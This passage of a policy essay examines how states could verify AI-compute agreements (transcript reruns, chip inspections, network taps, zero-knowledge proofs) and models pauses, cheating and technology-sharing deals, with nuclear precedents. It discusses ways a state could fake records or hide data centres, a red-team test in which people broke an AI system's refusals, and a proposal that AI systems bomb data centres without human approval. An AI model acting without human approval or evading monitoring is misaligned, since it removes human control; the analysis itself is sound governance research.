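where $W_{i+k}$ is the version the company saved, $W'_{i+k}$ is the checker's result, and ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is needed because tiny differences between chips make even two honest runs drift apart.

If the transcript has 1,000 such stretches, checking 20 of them takes 2 per cent of the original computing. The checker has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false stretch if 100 are false, but only an 18 per cent chance if 10 are. For the 1.8-million-chip-day run, even 2 per cent would keep 400 chips busy for 90 days.

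A more serious weakness is that a company might be able to fake a transcript that passes the checks. Researchers had already fooled the method that Shavit adapted, and a government might use more computing power to fake a transcript than it used for the training run. The checker could require the company to commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it does not yet know which moments the chips will record. The checker can also keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

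Committing to the data in advance does not obviously work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training. Reinforcement learning has become a major source of progress since 2023, so this problem matters more now than when Shavit described it.

### What the inspectors look at

A company might switch off recording on some of its chips. Inspectors would therefore choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. The company could remove the storage drives and send the chips to a neutral site, so that no inspector would need to enter its data centre.

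Suppose the company secretly trains a model on 20,000 of its 200,000 chips for several months. If each chip saves a copy about every ten days, it has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. By Shavit's formula, inspectors need to examine only 24 randomly chosen chips to have a 90 per cent chance of finding one that took part. If the secret run uses 2,000 chips, they need to examine 242. The number of inspections depends on the share of chips that the run uses, so a larger company needs more only if the run uses a smaller share of its chips.

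Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors could probably catch any training run of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide within a month of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The calculation covers only runs at least twice as large as the agreed limit, because a copy of the model from early in a run does not prove that the company later exceeded the limit.

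The other chips need explaining too. Over 90 days, the company's 200,000 chips provide 18 million chip-days. If China can confirm the 1.8 million for the declared run and another 15.7 million for serving customers, 500,000 chip-days remain, which is too few for a forbidden run. But confirming the 15.7 million means checking work that contains customers' private data.

Scher and Thiergart think one solution is especially promising because it requires no access to code. Engineers would divide the chips that serve customers into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange in a big training run.

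### Whose computer does the checking?

Shavit proposes to rerun the samples on a small "trusted cluster" with no connection to the outside world. The company would load its real transcript there, the cluster would check it against the earlier hashes, and only the verdict would leave the cluster. Both countries would have to trust this cluster completely, but nuclear experts have found it very hard to build even simple electronics that two rivals trust.

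An inspector who measures the radiation from a nuclear warhead could learn how it works. Researchers have therefore developed information barriers, devices that take the measurement, compare it with the expected one and show only a green or a red light. The host worries that the device secretly stores the measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green every time.

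The missile sensor of the 1980s avoided the worst of this problem because it measured neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts from any country can check such a physical measurement against an objective standard. No such standard exists for judging whether an AI system will cause harm.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that are hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Rerunning AI training requires some of the most complex chips in existence, so Cankaya abandons the idea of a machine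 that both sides trust.

In Cankaya's design, the inspected country, its rival and a third party each install their own computers in a sealed area of the data centre. All the computers receive the same records and repeat the same work, and no result leaves unless they agree. The computers that do the heavy computation are not given the answer the company claimed, so they cannot copy it. Glass splitters duplicate whatever leaves the area, so the company can see exactly what the rival country receives. Both sides can examine a splitter under a microscope, because it is only two strands of glass fused together.

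Other devices, called network taps, would hash all the data that enters or leaves the monitored machines. The rival would receive only the hashes and could later ask to check any of them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes such a device, whose designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would record what passed through, but other tools would be needed to determine whether the work was allowed.

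Cankaya wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The design is still a draft, and it is better suited to monitoring a model that is serving users than one in training. A few hundred chips can serve users behind a single tap, but the 20,000 chips in the declared training run exchange so much data that the sealed boundary might have to enclose all of them, or the taps would have to handle much faster links.

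### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose an inspector who cannot tell red from green holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. The host wants to prove that the colours differ without revealing which ball is red. The inspector hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again. The host then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the host would have to guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers convince the inspector that the colours differ. The inspector still does not know which ball is red.

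A company could use the same principle to prove that the transcript behind its hashes describes a run of 1.8 million chip-days. China would need neither the transcript nor a trusted computer to check the proof. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than the work it describes. In 2023, Shavit ruled the method out for large training runs, and *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) still treats the extra computing as a barrier for large language models. Cankaya keeps the method as a backup in case it becomes practical.

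*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a model's answers with much less computation. The company commits to every intermediate step of the calculation, then reveals a few steps that the checker picks at random. But the revealed steps can expose some of the model's internal numbers, and the method's developers have not yet added the zero-knowledge part that would hide them.

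Some rules also depend on more than a calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug, where only a laboratory test can show whether it works. A rule that a model must not be able to help build a weapon is similar, because experts have to decide which tests would reveal that ability, and a proof about the computation cannot show whether they chose the right ones.

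An AI auditor could handle less precise questions. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a language model examines confidential files inside a sealed computing environment and answers a limited number of questions about them. The limit keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take 100 billion sessions. But a single bit is enough to reveal whether a company uses a particular training method, so the limit protects a model's weights far better than it protects the ideas behind them.

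Daley describes recent work on minimal disclosure that measured such leaks and reduced them in six narrow verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show engineers could do the same for a whole agreement.

### When the records do not match

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the company cannot produce a record that matches its hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different result from the one the company declared, the declaration may be false, or there may have been a technical fault. If the countries' computers disagree with each other, the check gives no result and the states have to investigate.

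The system would often malfunction even when nobody was cheating. Cankaya expects it to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one error in a million would cause a false alarm every day. A state that cheated could then blame the violation on another malfunction, and a nervous rival could mistake a real malfunction for cheating. The states would have to test the system beforehand to learn how often it malfunctions on its own.

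Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. China would first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular problem, then demand closer checks on the machines involved. After that it could ask the company to pause those machines, and finally impose limited penalties. Each stage exposes more of the company's work, which gives a rival a reason to provoke disputes. The two states would therefore need to limit how often a dispute could lead to closer inspection.

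### What a state could prove soon, and what it could not

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal verification system would prove that a state is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. Its study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), considers several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Ben Harack, the study's lead author, concluded in Lawfare in 2026 that verification is possible but not trivial.

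How soon it is possible depends on the claim:

| Claim | Could a state prove it? |
|---|---|
| This site has about 20,000 chips | Yes, as soon as it admits inspectors |
| The declared run used 1.8 million chip-days | Probably soon, if it accepts close inspection |
| This model got a certain score on an agreed test | Probably soon, though current chips may not resist state hackers |
| Our declared chips did no other large training run | Only with much better monitoring |
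| We have no hidden data centre | No, but it can limit how large one could be |
| Our researchers have found no better training method | No |

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about the earlier claims because physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. In 2024, most of the methods they surveyed still needed years of research. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on such tools. Amodo is developing some of the hardware itself.

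Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. If each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, together they would catch 98 per cent of violations. In practice they would share some weaknesses. For instance, the taps and sensors both rely on secure computers to analyse their data. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that threatens or rewards its staff.

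A state that wants to cheat will also choose the violation least likely to be caught. If China would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, that state will build a hidden data centre.

Counting chips at the factory limits how many a state could hide, but even a small gap in the records could leave enough for large undeclared runs. If the factories made 10 million chips and owners can account for 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for five runs like the declared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that only one analysis supports the claim that hidden sites with the power of about 10,000 H100 chips, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s, can be detected. Researchers have hardly studied what happens when a state actively conceals such sites.

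Discoveries are even harder to detect, because an idea leaves no trace that a satellite or power meter could pick up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including limits on secret projects. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might reveal it.

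This would work much less well in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would do most of the research. A company could prove exactly how many chip-days its AI researchers had used, but its rival would have to see the research itself to know whether they had discovered anything.

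## Whether a warning would leave time to respond

Detecting a broken agreement does little good if the country that broke it already has a decisive lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how long one country would have to act if another secretly resumed AI research during a joint pause. In Gan's model, this window shrinks even while both countries keep their promises, because both go on installing chips that either could later use to cheat. Gan built the model to test AI 2040 and similar agreements. AI 2040 is a plan for the United States and China to pause the most advanced AI research for five years.

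### Why a leader that stops can stay ahead for a year

The follower in Gan's model advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), much of China's progress comes from training models on the outputs of American ones and from using algorithms that Americans discovered. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

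If the leader stops, the follower takes longer to catch up than the length of the lead, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows and there is less left to copy. Suppose the follower is six months behind, and one unit of progress is what the leader normally achieves in a month. While the leader is still advancing, the follower keeps pace by gaining one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Six months after the leader stops, the follower has covered about 4.1 of the 6 units but is gaining only 0.45 a month. Diffusion keeps slowing, so the follower needs another six months to cover the rest.

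In general, the catch-up time is

$T=\dfrac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\dfrac{\delta G}{a}\right)$

where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is what the follower gains each month from its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. In the example, G is 6, a is 0.2 and δ is 0.133, which gives 12 months. A follower that kept pace without copying anything would catch up in six.

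In Gan's full model, which also allows for AI speeding up research as it improves, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. Gan inferred this share, which nobody has measured, from a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. In the simpler formula, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94 per cent, and an eight-month lead 58 per cent.

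A leader could use that year to make AI safer without any agreement. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, and a joint pause of the same length cuts it to 27 per cent. The leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for longer, but a joint pause of 24 months cuts the risk to 7 per cent. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's very pessimistic example and on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI. If the follower keeps developing its AI afterwards, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79 per cent.

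### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In a joint pause, both countries stop improving their AI and stop adopting new methods, so the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes their computing capacity still doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause therefore has the same models it had on the first day, but its own research runs four times as fast.

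A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, but one that waits a year needs only 8.61, and one that waits two years needs 5.74. Extra chips do not speed up diffusion in the model, so the catch-up time does not fall to a quarter of its starting value.

A detection deadline that was safe at the start of a pause can become useless without anyone noticing. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to detect any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before that. Gan suggests tightening the deadline as the pause goes on, or ending the pause sooner.

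### How much monitoring the two countries would pay for

Gan next asks whether both countries would join such a pause and keep to it. In the main example, survival is worth 1 to each country, and control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them gets away with cheating. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both race.

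| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival gets ahead | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries would rather pause together than race. Without monitoring, however, each does better by advancing whatever the other does, so they race.

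Suppose that monitoring would detect a secret programme m times a month on average, at random moments. The chance that the programme escapes detection throughout a response window of w months is then $e^{-mw}$. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own research, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheating country then also gets 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

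$3.2\,e^{-mw}+1.0\,(1-e^{-mw})\le 2.5$

which simplifies to

$m\ge\dfrac{\ln(2.2/1.5)}{w}=\dfrac{0.383}{w}$

With a window of 12 months, monitoring has to produce at least 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months, to deter cheating. At that rate, the chance of catching a violation in time is only 32 per cent. This is enough because a country that gets caught loses 1.5 compared with keeping the agreement, while one that escapes gains only 0.7.

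Each country must also gain at least as much from the pause as it loses from the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, and Gan sets the loss to each at 27 times m, the number of findings a month. Neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At the start, the countries need less monitoring than that, so a deal is possible.

As the window shrinks, the monitoring they need becomes more expensive:

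| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the deal after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the deal stops being worthwhile when the window reaches 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, at month 18.9. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than accept it.

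### What would make the agreement last longer

Gan varies the main example, in which the countries plan to pause for 36 months:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No deal |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting research takes one month | 14.8 |
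| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | No deal |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. From 31.8 months on, the planned pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so this kind of cheating would no longer work. That figure does not mark the point at which monitoring becomes too expensive.

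Safety research makes the pause more valuable. Gan assumes that the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement made the follower learn as fast as the leader, the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10 per cent risk in the example raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less to gain by cheating and more reason to pay for monitoring. The leader could help by sharing its safety knowledge, which in Gan's model does not help the follower catch up.

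Sharing knowledge about capabilities is riskier for such an agreement. It would reduce the follower's fear of falling permanently behind, but it would also use up the lead that gives the leader time to respond. If the two countries are exactly level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating country ahead, and the window depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. With equal compute, the deal never works if a lead of six months of normal progress is decisive, and it lasts until month 12.4 if the lead must be 12 months.

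A similar problem arises if the two sides are equal only in chips. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, a deal could start, but by Gan's formulas it would last only about five months.

### Which of the assumptions matter most

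Gan says there is no evidence on which to base the values placed on survival and control. The risks in the main example are also much lower than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8, or −0.2. The leader would do better to let its rival win than to restart, and because the rival would know this, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating.

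Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the leader's threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the deal works from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth less and the deal lasts only until month 0.1. Because the dates vary so much between versions, the paper's more useful finding is that growing compute shortens the window, which holds in every version that has one.

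The leader could cheat too. The main example assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If the leader needs only a year's worth of normal progress to gain a decisive advantage, this window also shrinks as compute grows, and the deal ends at month 12.4.

Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as a victory for the follower, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower moves ahead, but then has nobody left to copy, and its own research is slow. After the pause ends, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating would be decisive only if the follower could exploit its temporary lead before then.

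Other assumptions make the agreement look safer than it would be. The monitoring that deters cheating at the start would still let 68 per cent of attempts succeed. Even the most monitoring that both countries would pay for would miss 51 per cent. Reducing the share missed to 10 per cent would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that thinks its survival depends on the agreement might not accept that risk, even if its rival has no incentive to cheat.

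The price of monitoring also leaves out the loss of secrets to inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman see as the main reason arms control is rare. The amount of monitoring needed doubles over the first two years of Gan's pause, and the loss of secrets would probably grow with it. Including this loss would make the deal end sooner. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, but Cankaya expects frequent false alarms from real monitoring equipment, so a technical fault could restart the race.

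### Why detection needs a prepared response

In 1960 the strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection deters a government from cheating only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. He returned to the problem in a 1961 article, which Roberts (2001) discusses in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. If the injured country only restores the military balance that existed before the agreement, the violator may think it has little to lose, a view Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He expected that threatening to go further, for example with a lasting military build-up, would deter cheating better.

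The response in Gan's model is the weaker kind because the injured country only resumes the race. It still deters cheating because the violator loses the benefits of the pause. By Gan's formulas, the deal would last until about month 30.6 if the penalty left the violator with nothing instead of 1.0. But the injured country must be willing to impose that penalty. Ikle warned that governments may be unwilling to punish one violation if doing so endangers long-term policies they value more, and that countries willing to punish must accept higher military spending and a greater risk of an arms race.

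Each month a country needs to restart its research also shortens Gan's agreement by about four months. Governments would have to settle beforehand what evidence is enough to restart, who decides, and which chips and researchers to return to the research. If they begin arguing about these questions only after an alarm, they could use up much of the time they have to respond.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) suggests the time to respond could be far shorter than Gan calculates. Under AI 2040, the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 as when the pause on software progress began around 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about two weeks in 2033 and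 perhaps a day in 2040. Gan assumes ten times the compute makes research only about three times as fast. In Gan's model, a full-speed takeoff runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a two-year pause shortens it from 18 months to 6.5.

If a country had only days, restarting its own research might not be enough. AI 2040 would instead let the United States and China each destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that either would do so, because the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also deter the injured country from enforcing the agreement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return and suffer enormous economic damage. It could still lose the race, since American developers might have copied their best models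 to another site beforehand.

As a possible fix, Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would be hard to reconcile with Trump and Xi's November agreement on human involvement in military operations.

It may also be unclear when to act. Radar can show that a country has launched nuclear missiles, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that the evidence of an AI violation might be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. The critique also objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before the two sides start destroying computers. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured arrangement would be much better than none.

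### How an AI agreement could end

An agreement might also collapse without any cheating. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis estimates a 48 per cent chance that the plan would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The chips built in the meantime would then make the race faster than if the countries had never paused.

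For this reason, Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of compute first and letting software improve slowly. This would remove the cause of Gan's shrinking window. The drawbacks are that better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and that improving software may be a less safe way to make AI more capable. But if the approach failed, governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built.

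An agreement that succeeds also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when governments should raise a limit on training compute. The major arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave, and none defines when its purpose is complete.

A fixed end date for the agreement's limits is easy to check, but AI may not be any safer by then, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A long period without AI accidents is weak evidence that the limits can safely end, because the agreement would have kept the more powerful systems from being built. Someone who wanted to prolong the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

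Progress in safety research is the best guide to the risk, but it is harder to measure. In one test, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get an AI system to answer ten harmful questions, and none got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would use this time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. The agreement in Gan's main example would fail long before five years had passed. Unlike Gan's, Finke's agreement would limit the size of training runs while other research continued, but under both, a growing stock of chips would make a violation more dangerous.

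Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The main worry is that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up. The fastest anyone has built a leading data centre so far is about four months, so members would have roughly that long to respond. This notice period suits a country that leaves openly. But if a country that had discovered cheating also had to wait four months before restarting its research, Gan's deal would hold for less than four months. The agreement would need to let that country respond immediately.

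## Sharing technology in exchange for restraint

A country that leads in a dangerous technology could offer its rival useful knowledge in return for a promise not to pursue the most dangerous part. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and in return gained a right to share in civilian nuclear technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether two states racing to build AI could make a similar deal.

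### How the deal works

The model has a leader and a follower, each with a stock of AI knowledge. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Eventually one discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, but neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be. The winner is better off and the loser worse off in every later period.

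Ordinary discoveries are useful too, especially to a state that has them to itself. In the main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period if only one state has it, and 0.45 to each state if both do. If the leader has five discoveries and the follower has three of the same ones, the leader gets 3.15 per period and the follower gets 1.35. If the leader shares a fourth, its payoff falls to 2.7 and the follower's rises to 1.8.

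Under the deal, the follower does no research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap never changes. The follower gets a steady supply of free, tested technology. The leader knows it will reach the breakthrough first and that its rival will not cause accidents along the way. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting as they would without one, which usually means racing.

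### Why the leader cannot simply pay

If a leader paid its rival in money to stay out of the race, it would keep all its discoveries to itself, so the gap would grow. Suppose a follower ten discoveries behind would give up even without payment. Once the gap reached ten, the leader would have no reason to keep paying. When the gap is nine, the follower knows the next discovery will end the payments, so it does better to resume the race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at nine, which gives the follower a reason to resume at eight. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step back to the first payment, so the deal never starts. A single large payment also fails, because the follower can take the money and race anyway.

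Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader's incentive to keep its word does not weaken over time.

Payments do work in some versions of the model, for example when discoveries are so rare that even the last stage of payments would last a long time. Sharing works but payments fail when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is probably far off. In an intelligence explosion, discoveries would come quickly, but the breakthrough might be close. In the main example, the leader makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough, so the deal lasts 25 periods on average. If one discovery in two were the breakthrough, the deal would last only five periods on average, and the follower would have much less to gain from it.

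The leader never shares the breakthrough, and nothing restrains the leader after achieving it. In the example, a follower that loses the race is worse off by 4 each period, about as much as it gains from nine shared discoveries. A government that expected the winner to end its independence would consider the loss far greater, and no amount of older technology would make up for it.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

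In the main example, the deal works at only one distance:

| Follower is behind by | Would the follower accept? | Would the leader share? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, it has a good chance of winning | Yes | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it will probably win anyway | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, and it requires high stakes. If losing the race reduced a state's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the follower would accept a deal at any distance from the leader, but the leader would always refuse because it would not fear a race enough to agree.

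Other assumptions give different results. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower that is far behind gives up on its own, and the leader shares nothing. If accidents are costly enough, the leader may share even with a distant follower, just to stop its risky research. If ordinary discoveries are worth a lot, no deal is possible, whatever the gap between leader and follower.

### What happens if the two states cannot watch each other

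In one extension of the model, the follower can do research in secret, but making much use of its discoveries would expose it, as would an accident. For some parameter values, the follower still gains by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. But when the breakthrough is probably far off, or accidents are likely or harmful, the follower does better by keeping the deal even though nobody is checking, because the small chance of winning in secret does not justify the cost of the research.

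A second extension lets the leader hide its discoveries. The follower can then no longer ask for one old discovery for each new one, so the leader promises to share one on a fixed schedule. If the leader has bad luck and finds nothing for a long time, the scheduled deliveries use up its lead. The deal can then collapse because the follower cannot tell whether the leader has nothing left to share or has broken its promise. The deal still works for some parameter values.

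Stafford and Trager test these two kinds of secrecy separately, so they do not show that a deal could survive both at once. They also argue that large-scale cheating would be visible in practice because a state would have to hire researchers and acquire equipment. Hiring would be a less useful sign of cheating if AI systems did the research.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that did not have it. Many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and American intelligence had judged several of them capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967. Article III of the final treaty requires members without nuclear weapons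 to accept inspections, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works on both halves of the bargain. Its inspectors check that members are not using nuclear material for weapons, and its advisers help them run civilian programmes, prevent reactor accidents and protect nuclear fuel from theft. The advice also benefits the countries that provide it, because an accident or a stolen bomb could harm them too.

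About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. It is hard to know how much of this restraint is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since many of the others rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. The scholar Dane Swango doubts that the treaty traded technology for restraint at all. When it was concluded in 1968, the United States had not committed to helping countries that gave up the bomb, and it was willing to help some that did not join. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help still mattered to the countries the superpowers wanted to sign. Swango's own account supports them, because it describes allies and non-aligned states insisting that they could not join without something in return.

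### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that even seemingly harmless help, such as training nuclear scientists or supplying a research reactor, generally made countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. If that is right, the technology that the IAEA's bargain offers states in exchange for restraint also helps them build weapons.

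Four critics, Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), responded to the finding in *Correspondence*. Kroenig had found in his own research that states were more likely to get the bomb if they received sensitive help, such as help with plants that produce bomb material. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for a civilian reactor first.

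Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes it technically easier to build a bomb but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Other countries watch the programme, so they are more likely to notice secret weapons work. A country that depends on foreign fuel and reactors also has more to lose from sanctions.

The effect of the help may depend on the conditions attached to it. Fuhrmann's study also found that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's test, most major suppliers began to insist that countries join non-proliferation agreements before receiving help. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, whose research Stafford and Trager cite, found that this persuaded some countries to join. Before then, suppliers often had other motives. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*,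 Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers mostly wanted to strengthen useful relationships. He found very little evidence that they were trying to prevent the spread of weapons.

Suppliers have also held back the most dangerous knowledge. Enrichment and reprocessing plants can produce the material for a nuclear bomb, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the United States has tried for decades to keep this technology even from its closest partners. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling it to any country that did not already have it, but the suppliers could not agree.

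Iran is a member of the treaty but acquired the technology anyway. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, recalls that Iran boasted of having everything needed for a bomb, including uranium enriched almost to weapons grade. He says it also denied that it meant to build one. Grossi concedes that the treaty system has failed to stop several countries but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

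The record partly fits the Goldilocks effect. The superpowers made concessions because some countries were close to building a bomb, and most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they were not very close. India and Israel, which were among the closest, stayed out, but both had hostile neighbours, which could explain their choice just as well.

The treaty is a weaker precedent for an AI deal between the United States and China. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a small country under an ally's protection will take risks that a major power will not. China has no such protector, and the United States would be asking it to give up a technology that the United States would keep developing.

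### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a shield against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders worried that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to block their retaliation. Reagan offered to share the shield with Mikhail Gorbachev at their 1985 summit in Geneva, but according to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find the offer credible.

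Reagan tried again in Reykjavik in October 1986. The American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the first afternoon records him proposing that both countries eliminate their ballistic missiles and sign a treaty under which the United States would share the benefits of the shield. He reminded Gorbachev that the United States had offered to give up its atomic bombs when no other country had any. Gorbachev answered that handing over the products of high technology would be "a second American Revolution", and that he could not take the offer seriously because the Americans were unwilling to give his country oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories.

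Reagan replied that he would abandon the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. The next morning, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he argued that the United States would share its research out of self-interest, because the technology would not threaten anyone if everyone had it.

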